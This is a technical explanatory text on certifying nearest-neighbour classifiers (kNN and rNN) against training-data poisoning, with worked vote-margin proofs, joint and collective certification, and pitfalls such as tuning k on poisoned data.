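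This explains an apparent disagreement about methods that divide the training data among voters. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, say that these methods protect against backdoors, assuming that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data. Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, claim that these methods cannot be used to reason about backdoor attacks at all. Wang and Feizi are right if their assumption holds. A defender can check this for a known trigger by adding it to test images and running a classifier trained on trusted data. For unknown triggers, the proof would also have to cover changes to the test input. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to add such changes to their optimisation problem, but their reported experiments do not include a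 backdoor attack.

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot calculate CA(e) for that trigger in advance. They can still certify each input as it arrives, whether or not it contains a trigger, because the certificate depends only on the votes for that input.

### When the data in hand may already be poisoned

If D is clean, CA(e) is a forecast of the damage an attacker could do. If D may already be poisoned, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the test accuracy of a classifier trained on the clean set, provided the attacker made at most e changes. The bound holds because poisoning size is symmetric, so the clean set is one of the sets D* in the definition.

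The defender usually cares more about whether the attacker has altered a particular prediction. They can measure the accuracy of the classifier they have, as long as the attacker has not tampered with the test set too, but they cannot measure whether a prediction was altered. The individual certificates help because they also cover the clean training set. In the invented test set above, all 740 certified predictions match those the clean data would have given, including the 40 wrong ones, so the attacker did not cause those 40 mistakes.

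If an attacker has flipped a prediction using at most e changes, undoing those changes would flip it back, so a sound method cannot certify that prediction for e. The uncertified predictions therefore include every one the attacker flipped within this budget, along with others that are safe but that the method could not certify. A defender who has a person review all uncertified predictions will catch every prediction the attacker altered, provided the attacker made at most e changes.

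## Certifying one kNN or rNN prediction

Certifying a nearest-neighbour prediction takes little more work than making it, because the votes that settle the label also determine how many changes it can survive. For one test input, the procedure is:

1. Find the voters, which are the k closest training examples in kNN and all training examples within distance r in rNN.
2. Count the votes for each label. Call the winning label a and the runner-up b, and write s_a and s_b for their votes.
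3. Set t to 1 if a would win a tie with b, and to 0 if b would win it.
4. Compute the certified size of the prediction:

$$e^* = \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + t}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Jia and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the classifier still predicts a after training on any set within poisoning size e* of the original. In the earlier example with k = 9 and eight stars against one triangle, the vote margin s_a − s_b is 7, so e* is 3 whichever label wins ties. The formula divides by two because one change can move a vote from a to b, which shrinks the margin by two.

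If several labels share second place, b is the one that ranks highest in the tie-breaking order, since it is the most dangerous rival.

### Why ties need a fixed order

Two kinds of tie can occur. Training examples may be equally far from the test input, and labels may get equally many votes.

Ties in distance are common when inputs can take only a few values. Suppose a spam filter records whether each of 20 words appears in an email, and k is 10. If two training emails are closest to the test email and 30 others tie for the next distance, kNN must pick eight of those 30. Jia and colleagues note that it usually breaks such ties at random. If the software redraws after someone adds one irrelevant email, up to eight voters may change at once, so we can no longer say that one change to the training data replaces at most one voter.

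They solve this by ranking the training examples in a fixed order and letting the higher-ranked example win each tie. The order of any two clean examples must not depend on the poisoned ones. A cryptographic hash function can supply such an order. It turns any piece of data into a fixed-length string that is always the same for the same data and almost never the same for different data. The defender hashes each example's input and label together and ranks the examples by their hashes. Adding or deleting other examples doesn't change these hashes. Identical copies of an example share a hash, but they also share a label, so it doesn't matter which copy votes.

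The guarantee holds even if an attacker tries many poisoned examples until one has a high-ranking hash, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned example can become a voter.

In their experiments, Jia and colleagues use a simpler order, the position of each example in the dataset. This works as long as the remaining examples keep their relative order, for instance when the software deletes rows or appends new ones at the end, but it can fail if the data are reshuffled. The developers of scikit-learn, a Python library, warn in the manual page *Nearest Neighbors* that if neighbours k and k + 1 are equally distant but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Hashes depend only on content, so reshuffling does not affect them.

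rNN needs no order for training examples, because everything at distance r or less gets a vote. Both classifiers need one for labels. Jia and colleagues number the labels and let the higher number win. Whatever the order is, the defender has to fix it without reference to the training data. Under a rule such as "the more common class wins", an attacker could reverse the outcome of a tie by adding examples far away from the test input.

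The extreme case is an rNN test input with no training examples in range. All labels then have zero votes, the top-ranked label wins, and the formula gives e* = 0. This is correct because one planted example would decide the vote.

### The proof

Let D* be any training set with poisoning size e ≤ e* relative to the original. By definition, e actions turn the original into D*, each an addition, a removal or a modification. We can follow their effect on the voters one action at a time.

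We saw earlier that each action adds at most one vote and removes at most one vote in rNN, and replaces at most one voter in kNN. Only modifying a voter in kNN needs more care, because it is a removal followed by an addition. After the removal, the next closest example becomes the farthest voter. The modified example can only push out that replacement, so the two steps together replace just one voter.

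The fixed order matters here, because "farthest" and "next closest" each need to pick out one example even when distances are equal.

Each action therefore lowers the votes for a by at most one and raises the votes for any rival by at most one. Writing asterisks for the vote counts after the attack, we get

$$s_a^* - s_b^* \;\ge\; s_a - s_b - 2e$$

Rounding a number up and subtracting 1 gives a smaller number, so e*, and therefore e, is less than (s_a − s_b + t)/2. Rearranging gives s_a − s_b − 2e > −t, so the margin after the attack is greater than −t. Votes are whole numbers, so if t = 0, the margin is at least 1 and a wins outright. If t = 1, the margin is at least 0, and a wins either outright or on the tie-break.

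We also have to rule out the other labels. A label that started with fewer votes than b was at least one vote further behind a, so a's margin over it after the attack is greater than 1 − t. Since 1 − t is at least zero, a still has strictly more votes. A label that started with as many votes as b ranks below b, so it can do no better in a tie than b could. The prediction is therefore still a.

This argument follows the proof by Jia and colleagues, with the replacement of voters and the case of several labels spelled out. It works for any distance measure.

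### Seven votes to three

With k = 10, seven votes for a and three for b give a margin of 4. If b wins ties, t = 0 and e* = ⌈4/2⌉ − 1 = 1. If a wins ties, t = 1 and e* = ⌈5/2⌉ − 1 = 2. The table shows what happens as an attacker relabels a's voters one at a time.

| Labels flipped | Votes (a–b) | Prediction if b wins ties | Prediction if a wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7–3 | a | a |
| 1 | 6–4 | a | a |
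| 2 | 5–5 | b | a |
| 3 | 4–6 | b | b |

The prediction changes at two flips in one column and at three in the other, each time one flip beyond e*.

The tie-breaking order affects e* only when the margin is even. With two labels and an odd k, the margin is always odd, so t makes no difference. With three or more labels, t can matter for odd k too. If nine voters split 5–3–1, one flip from the winner to the runner-up makes it 4–4–1, so e* is 0 or 1 depending on which label wins the tie.

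### Why the bound is exact

The same thing happens for any vote count. Suppose the attacker relabels e* + 1 of the voters for a as b, where e* + 1 is (s_a − s_b + t)/2, rounded up if necessary. Each relabelling shrinks the margin by two, so the new margin is at most −t. If t = 0, b is tied or ahead, and it wins ties. If t = 1, b is ahead by at least one vote. In both cases the classifier no longer predicts a, so no proof method could certify the prediction for a budget larger than e*.

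Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) prove the matching result for kNN in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. The smallest number of replaced examples that can break a correct prediction is half the vote margin, rounded up, and their attack achieves it by relabelling examples. They count a tie as a success for the attacker, so their number equals e* + 1 with t = 0.

If the hashes include labels, relabelling an example changes its hash, so a voter that is exactly as far away as some non-voter might lose its place. The attacker can usually relabel other voters instead, or move the example closer if the budget allows changes to inputs. If neither is possible, the certificate is still valid, but the prediction may withstand slightly more than e* flips.

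Exactness also means that assuming the attacker can only flip labels usually doesn't enlarge the guarantee. That assumption let Levine and Feizi prove a much larger guarantee for their voting classifiers, but in nearest-neighbour voting each label is a vote, so flipping labels is already the most damaging attack.

### Attackers who can only add or only remove

The guarantee can be larger if the attacker cannot modify examples. The results for rNN and kNN differ, and both follow from counting votes.

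In rNN, one addition or removal moves the margin by at most one. The prediction therefore survives

$$s_a - s_b + t - 1$$

additions, removals or any mixture of the two. With seven votes to three and t = 0, that is 3. Three planted examples with label b make it 7–6, and a fourth makes it 7–7, which b wins. Three removals make it 4–3, and a fourth makes it 3–3. Removals have one exception: if b has no votes and a wins ties, no number of removals can change the prediction, because a still wins at zero votes each.

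Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, derive this limit for two labels with t = 0. They mainly study models that predict a number. Their rNN version predicts the median of its neighbours' values, and they want to prove that the prediction stays at or below a threshold. To do this, they treat each value up to the threshold as a vote for one label and each higher value as a vote for the other. If the values are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the threshold is 5.4, the vote is four to one, so the median stays at or below 5.4 after any two additions or removals. Adding three large values would raise the median to 5.5.

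Hammoudeh and Lowd say that this way of counting roughly doubles the guarantee that Jia and colleagues give for rNN. The number does roughly double, but part of the increase comes from the unit. Hammoudeh and Lowd count additions and removals, so a modification counts twice, as it does in the symmetric difference. In the 7–3 example, their guarantee of 3 covers only one modification, the same as e* = 1. In general, halving s_a − s_b + t − 1 and rounding down gives e*.

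The new bound covers some attacks that e* misses, such as one modification plus one addition, which leaves the vote at 6–5. For rNN, it makes sense to compute the symmetric-difference figure first and convert it to a poisoning size when a comparison requires one.

In kNN, an addition also pushes out the farthest voter, so the result depends on that voter's label. If the farthest voter supports a, planting an example with label b shrinks the margin by two. If it already supports b, the planted example just replaces one vote for b with another. Take the 7–3 vote again, with k = 10 and t = 0:

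- If the three voters for b are the closest, the first addition makes it 6–4 and the second 5–5. The prediction survives only one addition.
- If they are the farthest, the first three additions only replace them, and the vote stays at 7–3. The fourth makes it 6–4 and the fifth 5–5, so the prediction survives four.

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, use this idea to find how many examples an attacker must add. They hypothetically relabel the voters, from the farthest inwards, until the prediction becomes the attacker's chosen label. The number of relabelled voters is the number of examples to add. Ignoring ties, it is never more than k/2, rounded up. The problem is easy for one target input, but they prove that it is NP-hard to find the best place for even one added example when the aim is to change as many of a set of predictions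 as possible.

To turn the attack calculation into a certificate, a defender must repeat it for every losing label and subtract one from the smallest result. Checking only the runner-up is not enough. Suppose the nine nearest neighbours vote, from closest to farthest, four for a, two for c and three for b. An attacker who adds examples labelled b needs five to win outright, because the first three only replace votes b already had. An attacker who adds examples labelled c needs only three, although c started in third place.

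Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that every addition pushes out a vote for the winner, so they don't need to know the order of the voters. For two labels and an odd k, this gives e* again. The simpler figure never certifies too many additions, but in the second 7–3 case above, it would certify one when the prediction can survive four.

The effect of removing training examples from kNN depends on the examples just outside the current neighbourhood. Each time the attacker deletes a voter for a, the next closest example takes its place, and if that example also has label a, the vote count stays the same. To test whether i removals could change a prediction, Li and colleagues take the k + i closest examples, delete i with label a, and see which label wins among the k that remain. They prove that if some number of removals can change the result, any larger number can too, so a binary search can find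 the smallest sufficient number. With a limit of 180 removals on MNIST, the search takes eight checks instead of up to 180.

In the 7–3 example with t = 0 and two labels, the attacker needs five votes for b among the ten, so two more examples with label b have to move in. If they are the 11th and 12th closest, deleting two examples with label a is enough. If they are the 25th and 40th closest, the 40 closest examples include 35 with label a, and the attacker must delete 30 of them to reach 5–5. Gao and colleagues found that kNN on MNIST was much more robust to removals than to replacements or additions. We would expect this if most images near a test digit show the same digit, because the images that move in after a deletion would then usually show that digit too.

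For 7–3 with two labels and t = 0, the largest attacks that the prediction is sure to survive are as follows.

| What the attacker may do | kNN, k = 10 | rNN |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture, counted by poisoning size | 1 | 1 |
| Flip labels only | 1 | 1 |
| Add only | 1 to 4, depending on the order of the voters | 3 |
| Remove only | 1 or more, depending on the next closest examples | 3 |

### The k/2 ceiling

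The margin in kNN cannot exceed k, because there are only k votes. Even a unanimous prediction therefore has a certified size of at most k/2, rounded down. If k is even and the winner loses ties, the limit is one lower. With k = 1 we can certify nothing, and with k = 5 we can certify at most two changes.

A guarantee against 1,000 changes therefore requires at least 2,000 voters, nearly all in agreement. This is why Jia and colleagues use k = 5,000 by default, far more than one would choose for accuracy alone. The largest possible guarantee is then 2,500 changes, but this is practically unattainable on CIFAR-10. Each class has 5,000 training images, so a unanimous vote would require every image in the winning class to be closer to the test image than any image from another class.

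A larger k raises the maximum amount of poisoning that can be certified, but it also includes more distant neighbours, which are less likely to have the right label. On MNIST, Gao and colleagues found that as k grew, the number of replacements needed to change a prediction rose almost linearly, while accuracy without poisoning fell slightly. Jia and colleagues found a similar trade-off for both k and r.

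The ceiling for rNN is half the number of training examples within distance r of the test input, so it varies between inputs. If an unusual input has only three training examples within that distance, no method can certify its prediction for more than one change. In kNN, the same input would still get k votes, but many might come from distant examples.

### What the proof assumes

The proof above depends on several conditions about how the classifier works:

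- The value of k or r is the same for every training set within the budget. Li and colleagues object that users commonly choose k by testing candidate values on the training data, so a poisoned example far from the test input can influence the prediction by changing k.
- The distance between a test input and a training example depends on those two alone. Jia and colleagues mostly use a fixed formula that summarises the edges in each image. When they instead describe images with CLIP, a pre-trained neural network, they assume that nobody has poisoned it.
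- The search returns the true nearest neighbours, not approximate ones.
- Fixed orders settle ties between labels and, in kNN, between training examples.
- Every voter has exactly one vote. Some versions of kNN give closer neighbours more weight, and then a single example planted very near the test input could shift the margin by more than two.

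## From single predictions to a test-set figure

Once we know the certified size e* of every prediction in a test set, we can get a lower bound on certified accuracy by counting. Jia and colleagues give the rule in their Theorem 2:

$$CA(e) \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of test examples that are correct and have } e^* \ge e}{\text{number of test examples}}$$

They call this individual certification. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it pointwise certification, and Chen and colleagues call it sample-wise certification.

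Suppose an rNN classifier has three labels, cat, dog and owl. In a tie, owl beats dog and dog beats cat. The test set has six examples.

| Test example | True label | Votes (cat–dog–owl) | Prediction | Vote margin | t | e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 9–2–1 | cat | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | dog | 3–8–2 | dog | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | owl | 2–1–6 | owl | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | cat | 7–1–3 | cat | 4 | 0 | 1 |
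| 5 | dog | 1–4–3 | dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | owl | 8–0–2 | cat | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Five of the six predictions are correct, so the bound for e = 0 is the clean accuracy, 83%. For e = 1, example 5 no longer counts, which leaves 67%. For e = 2, example 4 no longer counts either, which leaves 50%. Only example 1 still counts for e = 3, giving 17%, and no example counts for e = 4. Example 6 never counts, because its prediction is stable but wrong.

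Plotted against e, the bound starts at the clean accuracy and steps down by one test example each time e passes the certified size of a correct prediction. With 10,000 test examples, the steps are so small that the plot looks like a smooth curve. A statement such as "certified half of the test images against 9 changes" gives the point where such a curve falls to 50%. For the bound here, that point is e = 2. The whole curve comes from one set of vote counts, so the calculation doesn't have to be repeated for each budget.

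The true CA(e) may be higher than this bound. We saw earlier that e* is exact when the attacker can relabel examples, apart from rare cases where distances tie in kNN. An attacker who targets a single correct prediction with e* below e can therefore break it. Any gap between the bound and the true CA(e) comes only from treating the test examples separately, as if the attacker could prepare a new training set for each.

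### Joint certification for rNN

To tighten the bound, Jia and colleagues certify several rNN predictions together. They group test examples with different predicted labels and show that an attacker with a single poisoning budget cannot change all the predictions in the group. They describe rNN as the first method to support joint certification, and Chen and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no other for poisoning attacks.

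Suppose an attacker removes a training example labelled cat. Every test input within distance r of that example loses a vote for cat. In a group with only one cat prediction, this can hurt only that prediction. The other members may also lose a vote for cat, but that doesn't weaken their predictions, which are for other labels.

An attacker with budget e can remove at most e examples and add at most e, which together amount to e modifications. Take one correct prediction in the group, with winner a and runner-up b. At best, all e additions become votes for b, which then has s_b + e votes. If the attacker also removes u of the votes for a, then a still has at least s_a − u. The prediction can change only if the remaining margin is −t or less:

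$$(s_a - u) - (s_b + e) \;\le\; -t$$

Solving for u gives the smallest number of removals that could break the prediction, which we can call its removal cost:

$$c = \max(s_a - s_b - e + t,\; 0)$$

A prediction that was wrong from the start counts as needing zero removals to break. Each removal can help break at most one prediction in the group, so the removals needed for all the broken predictions add up to at most e. To find the worst case, we add up the removals needed, starting with the predictions that need the fewest, and stop when the next one would push the total above e. If q of the group's m predictions fit within this limit, at least m − q stay correct, so certified accuracy on the group is at least (m − q)/m. This is Theorem 3 in the paper, in slightly different notation.

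Suppose e = 3 and two test points are correctly classified, one as cat and one as dog, each by seven votes to two for owl. Both margins are 5, and t = 0 because owl wins ties. Each prediction has e* = 2, which is less than e, so certifying them individually gives a certified accuracy of 0. Breaking each prediction takes 5 − 3 + 0 = 2 removals. Breaking both would take 4, more than the 3 allowed, so the attacker can break only one and the joint bound is 1/2.

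The attacker plants three points labelled owl within distance r of both test inputs, which makes both votes 7–5. Removing two cat points ties the cat vote at 5–5, and owl wins the tie. The one remaining removal reduces the dog vote to 6–5, so dog still wins.

Certifying a group of one prediction is equivalent to certifying it individually, because the removal cost exceeds e exactly when s_a − s_b + t > 2e, which is the same condition as e* ≥ e. Predictions that are safe individually therefore stay safe in any group.

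For an even budget e, the joint bound can never exceed the individual bound at e/2. If s_a − s_b + t is at most e, no removals are needed to change the prediction, so grouping cannot protect it. The remaining correct predictions are those that individual certification covers at e/2. For example, the joint bound at 1,000 changes is at most the individual bound at 500.

In Theorem 4, the figure for a whole test set is the total number of predictions that survive across all groups, divided by the number of test examples. This is valid for any division into groups, because it assumes the attacker can use the full budget and a different poisoned set for each group.

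The joint bound shows how many predictions survive, but not which ones. In the pair above, the attacker can break either the cat or the dog prediction. Someone who relies on one particular prediction still has to use its e*.

### Where the gain comes from

All the gains in this argument come from removals. If an attacker can only add examples, the removal budget is zero, and the predictions that change are exactly those whose margin the additions alone can overcome. Individual certification for an add-only attacker already identifies these predictions. Theorem 3 therefore does not help a system with open submission, where outsiders can only add examples.

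Joint certification helps more if the attacker can only remove examples. Each prediction in the cat-and-dog pair then takes five removals to break, so breaking both takes ten. The joint bound is 1/2 for budgets of five to nine removals, whereas individual certification gives 0 from five onwards.

The treatment of additions also overestimates the attacker, since it counts every added example as a vote for every runner-up in the group. That is impossible with only two labels, because an added dog counts against a cat prediction but can only support a dog prediction. Suppose e = 4, both margins are 5 and dog wins ties. Breaking the cat prediction takes five removed cats or added dogs, and breaking the dog prediction takes six removed dogs or added cats. Breaking both therefore takes eleven changes, but four modifications provide only eight, one removal and one addition each, so at least one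 prediction must survive. Theorem 3 counts all four additions against both predictions, which leaves 1 and 2 removals needed to break them. The total of 3 is within the 4 allowed, so the theorem gives a bound of 0.

Theorem 3 requires all predicted labels in a group to differ, but its proof only requires that no training example votes for the winning label at two members of the group. In the section on the definition of certified accuracy, test inputs A and B were both predicted star, by two votes to one, with ties going to star, and no training example could vote on both. Theorem 3 does not allow them in the same group, but the proof still applies. For e = 1, changing each prediction takes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 removal, the total of 2 exceeds the budget, and the bound is 1/2, which is the exact value. A defender could check for shared voters directly in the training set. The gain may be small on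 data like MNIST, where certifying large budgets takes thousands of votes per prediction and images of the same digit are likely to share many voters.

### Why the argument fails for kNN

In rNN, adding a training example never reduces any label's vote count. In kNN, an added example that becomes one of the k nearest neighbours displaces the farthest of them, so the winning label can lose votes even if the attacker removes nothing. A single added example can do this at many test inputs at once, whatever their predicted labels.

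Suppose k = 5, and the classifier predicts cat for one test input and dog for another, each by a unanimous vote. At both inputs the runner-up is owl, which has no votes but wins ties. Both margins are 5 and t = 0, as in the rNN pair, so the same formula would give a bound of 1/2 for e = 3. But if the attacker plants three owls closer to both test inputs than their third-nearest neighbours, they replace three cats at one input and three dogs at the other. Both votes become three to two for owl, and accuracy on the pair is 0.

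To describe this kind of attack geometrically, Vartanian and colleagues draw a ball around each test input. Enough copies of an example planted inside the ball can change that input's prediction, and copies planted where several balls overlap can change several predictions. Finding the best place for one added example, the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier, amounts to finding the point where the most valuable balls overlap. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in MNIST, their attack became up to 26% less effective on average, while prediction error rose by less than one percent.

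The same geometry may allow a limited form of joint certification for kNN. If the neighbourhoods of two test inputs, measured out to the k-th neighbour, do not overlap, no single added example can vote on both. An attacker who can only add examples then needs different ones to change each prediction. This argument fails if the attacker can remove examples, because each removal may extend a neighbourhood to a more distant example. Jia and colleagues report only individual certification for kNN.

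### A check on the sorting step

Anyone who implements Theorem 3 as printed should check how it orders the group. Jia and colleagues sort the predictions by vote margin, from largest to smallest, and give wrong predictions a margin of zero. Starting from the end of the list, they add up the votes needed to remove each prediction until the total would exceed e. This finds the predictions that take the fewest votes to remove only if sorting by margin also sorts them by votes needed, as the proof claims. That holds when two margins differ, because t can change the number of votes needed by only one, but predictions with equal margins may be in the wrong order.

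Here is a case that can be worked by hand. Let e = 2, and take two correct predictions:

- The owl prediction has a margin of 4 over dog. Owl wins ties, so t = 1 and the removal cost is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3.
- The cat prediction has a margin of 4 over dog. Cat loses ties, so t = 0 and the removal cost is 4 − 2 + 0 = 2.

The margins are equal, so the theorem allows either order. If cat comes first and owl last, we begin with owl, which takes 3 changes to break and is already over the budget. We would wrongly conclude that the attacker can break neither prediction and that certified accuracy on the pair is 1. Relabelling two cats as dogs makes the cat vote a tie, which dog wins, so accuracy falls to 1/2. With owl first and cat last, the same procedure gives the correct bound of 1/2.

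Sorting by removal cost instead of margin repairs the theorem, and the rest of the proof then holds. Jia and colleagues print the same pair of formulas in the conference paper and the longer technical report. The error probably has little effect on their curves, because it matters only when two members of a group have equal margins and the attacker's budget runs out within a few votes of the boundary, which should be uncommon with budgets of several hundred.

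A greedy count like this is safe when it sorts and sums the same quantity. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) ranks training labels by how much flipping each would narrow the gap between the predicted label's score and a rival's, then adds up these amounts until the rival is ahead. The resulting number of flips is therefore the true minimum.

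### Choosing the groups

Theorem 4 holds for any grouping, but some groupings give much better bounds than others. The simplest method in Jia and colleagues' paper, Random Division, forms groups at random, subject only to the rule that no two members of a group have the same predicted label, so with ten labels a group can have at most ten members.

Random grouping wastes places in the groups. The attacker can break a prediction with a removal cost of zero without using any budget, so that prediction takes a place that another with the same label could have used. A prediction that is already safe individually also gains nothing from being in a group. Grouping helps when the attacker has to spread one budget over many predictions that each have a nonzero removal cost.

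The improved method is called ISLAND, short for Isolation and Division. For a given e, it works as follows:

1. Compute the removal cost of every test example.
2. Set aside the wrong predictions and those with a removal cost of zero. They count as lost.
3. Set aside the correct predictions with e* ≥ e. They count as certified.
4. From the remaining examples, take the one with the highest removal cost for each predicted label, and put these into a group. Skip any label that has none left.
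5. Repeat step 4 until no examples remain, then apply Theorem 3 to each group.

For the six test examples at e = 3, examples 5 and 6 are lost and example 1 is certified. Examples 2, 3 and 4 have different predicted labels, so they can form one group. Their removal costs are 3, 2 and 1. The attacker can remove at most two of these predictions, because the two lowest costs already total 3, so at least one of the three must survive. Two of the six examples are therefore sure to stay correct, against one under individual certification. A random division might instead put examples 1, 3 and 5 together, pair 2 with 6, and leave 4 alone. Only one example would then be sure to stay correct, the same as under individual certification.

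| e | Individual certification | Joint certification with ISLAND |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

With 1,000 poisoned training examples on MNIST, Jia and colleagues found that joint certification raised the certified accuracy of rNN by 15.1 percentage points over individual certification, or about 1,510 of the 10,000 test images. The classifier and its predictions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a better proof. ISLAND also gave higher certified-accuracy curves than Random Division.

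ISLAND is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not always find the best grouping. Suppose e = 10, and two cat predictions and two dog predictions remain. If each label has one prediction that takes 6 poisoned examples to change and one that takes 4, ISLAND pairs 6 with 6 and 4 with 4. One prediction in the 6-and-6 pair survives, whereas pairing each 6 with a 4 would save none. If the numbers are 9 and 2 instead, ISLAND again saves one, but pairing each 9 with a 2 would save two. Jia and colleagues list better grouping methods as future work.

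A defender can try many groupings and keep the highest bound, because each grouping gives a valid lower bound for the same classifier. The best grouping may differ between budgets. If this produces a higher bound at 501 changes than at 500, the defender can use the higher bound at 500 too, since CA(e) never rises as e increases.

### A collective certificate for bagging

Chen and colleagues call their joint calculation for bagging collective certification. It relies on the fact that the same voters judge every test input.

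An example with three voters and three test inputs illustrates collective certification. Each prediction wins by two votes to one, with a different voter in the minority each time. An attacker who controls any one voter can flip the two predictions where that voter was in the majority, but not the third, where it already voted against the winning label. Individual certification gives 0, since an attacker can flip any given prediction by choosing the right voter, but collective certification gives one safe prediction out of three.

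For larger cases, they write the attack as an integer program, whose unknowns are yes-or-no choices. In its simpler form, the choice A_g is 1 if the attacker controls voter g and 0 otherwise. Write V(y) for the number of votes that label y received at a test input before the attack, f_g for the label that voter g chose there, and ŷ for the original prediction. After the attack, the votes for ŷ and for a rival y are at worst

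$$V(\hat{y}) - \sum_g A_g\,\mathbb{1}[f_g = \hat{y}] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(y) + \sum_g A_g\,\mathbb{1}[f_g \ne y]$$

A prediction counts as changed if a rival class now wins, with ties settled by a fixed order. The solver searches for the values of A_g that change the most predictions without exceeding the budget of controlled voters. To compute certified accuracy, we include only the predictions that were correct before poisoning.

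With ordinary bagging, the program needs one yes-or-no choice for every training example, because a single example can appear in the samples of many voters. Chen and colleagues therefore propose hash bagging, which assigns examples to voters by a hash of their content. If the samples do not overlap, hash bagging is the same as Levine and Feizi's partitioning, and the program needs only one choice per voter. On CIFAR-10 with 100 voters, this reduces the number of combinations from 2^50,000 to 2^100.

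On two binary datasets, one about bank marketing and one about electricity prices, the solver found exact answers within about 100 seconds. On image datasets with ten classes, it could not finish within the limit of two seconds per test example, so its bounds were looser. The certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 with 100 voters and hash bagging were as follows, with the budget counted as in the symmetric difference.

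| Budget | Individual certification | One program for the test set | Test set split into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.0% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 46.5% | 48.4% |
| 15 | 37.9% | 38.3% | 41.0% |
| 20 | 30.1% | 30.3% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 23.2% | 23.3% | 26.4% |

A single program for the whole test set would give the highest bound if the solver had unlimited time. Under the time limit, splitting the test set gave a higher bound because the solver got much closer to the optimum on small problems. Very small groups make the bound more conservative, so an intermediate group size works best. Without splitting, the guarantee grew roughly with the logarithm of computing time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount.

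The gains in the table are between 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points. Ordinary bagging with 50 voters gained more at the smallest budget tested, rising from 26.2% to 33.4%, but its certified accuracy was zero at the next budget with either method. No collective certificate of this kind can certify any prediction once the attacker can influence more than half of the voters.

These gains are smaller than the 15.1 points for rNN on MNIST, but the comparison is rough because the datasets, budgets and clean accuracies differ. One structural reason to expect less from bagging is that a controlled voter can cast a hostile vote on every test input at once, whereas removing a training example from rNN takes away a vote for only one predicted label. Chen and colleagues point out that a certificate designed for a particular type of model could prove more by using what is known about how that model learns.

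## Checking that the guarantee covers the whole system

The certified size e* covers only attacks that act through the votes. In a working classifier, developers often use the training data for other steps too, such as choosing k, learning and scaling the features, or deciding which examples to discard. If a poisoned example can affect any of these steps, one change to the raw data may alter many votes, and e* does not hold for the whole system.

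### Choosing k on poisoned data

Users commonly choose k by cross-validation. They split the training set into groups, often ten, and classify the examples in each group using the remaining groups as training data. They do this for every candidate k and keep the one with the lowest average error.

An attacker can exploit this with examples far from the test input. Suppose the candidates are 9 and 25, and cross-validation on 1,000 clean examples gives 40 errors for k = 9 and 41 for k = 25, so the user picks 9. For one test input, the nine closest examples vote eight stars to one triangle, so e* is 3. The next 16 examples are all triangles. The attacker now plants two examples in a distant region, where k = 9 mislabels both and k = 25 gets both right. The errors become 42 and 41, the user picks 25, and triangles win by 17 votes to eight. Two changes have flipped the prediction even though e*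 is 3 and neither planted example votes on the test input.

Li and colleagues call this indirect influence and describe the analysis by Jia and colleagues as "unsound" because it considers only poisoned examples near the test input. Their criticism is correct for any system that tunes k on its training data. The theorem is still true, because Jia and colleagues state it for a given classifier, and they set k to 5,000 by default. However, they adjusted r to match the clean accuracy of other methods, which changed it from the default of 20 to 21 on CIFAR-10. Their curve is valid for r = 21, but anyone who repeats the adjustment on data that may be poisoned has to account for it.

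The simplest solution is to choose k on a separate, trusted dataset and then keep it fixed. That dataset must supply both the validation examples and the neighbours that vote on them, because an attacker who can poison the neighbours can influence which k looks best.

A defender who must tune k on untrusted data can certify the prediction for every candidate. If all candidates give the same label, the certified size for the whole procedure is at least

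$$\min_{k \in K} e^*_k$$

where K is the list of candidates and e*_k is the certified size for one of them. Whichever k the poisoned data lead to, the label is safe for that k. If the candidates are 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, with certified sizes of 420, 900 and 700, the prediction is safe against 420 changes. The list must not contain small values, because k = 1 has a certified size of 0 and would reduce the minimum to 0.

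The defender can often rule out some candidates. Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, calculate lower and upper limits on each candidate's cross-validation error on the clean data. Suppose the ranges for four candidates are 10–20%, 10–30%, 30–40% and 30–50%. The last two cannot have the lowest error, because the first candidate's error is at most 20%, so only the first two need certifying.

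*Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents the researchers' later version of the method, for mislabelled data. They tested it on 649 student records, of which at most one had a wrong label. The method certified 60.0% of the test predictions, while checking every possible dataset showed that 70.8% were robust.

This version appears to have a gap, because its limits on the error account for wrong labels among a validation example's neighbours but not for a wrong label on the example itself. Correcting that label can add an error for one k and remove an error for another, so a candidate that the method ruled out might win. If at most n labels can be wrong, raising the top of each range by n errors and lowering the bottom by n would close the gap.

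### Certified, falsified or unknown

In *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, Li and colleagues also look for proof that a prediction can change. Their attacker can only remove training examples, up to n of them. The method first applies the removal test described earlier to every candidate k. It deletes n examples with the predicted label from the k + n closest, then counts the votes of the remaining k. No other n removals can hurt the predicted label more, because none can bring in a voter from beyond the k + n closest. If the same label wins for every candidate k, the prediction is certified without cross-validation, often in less than a second.

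The candidate values of k in the experiments ranged from 1 to a tenth of the training-set size. For k = 1, the quick check succeeds only if the n + 1 closest examples all have the same label. With n = 180 on MNIST, the 181 closest images must all show the same digit. Even so, the quick check certified 75% of the test images.

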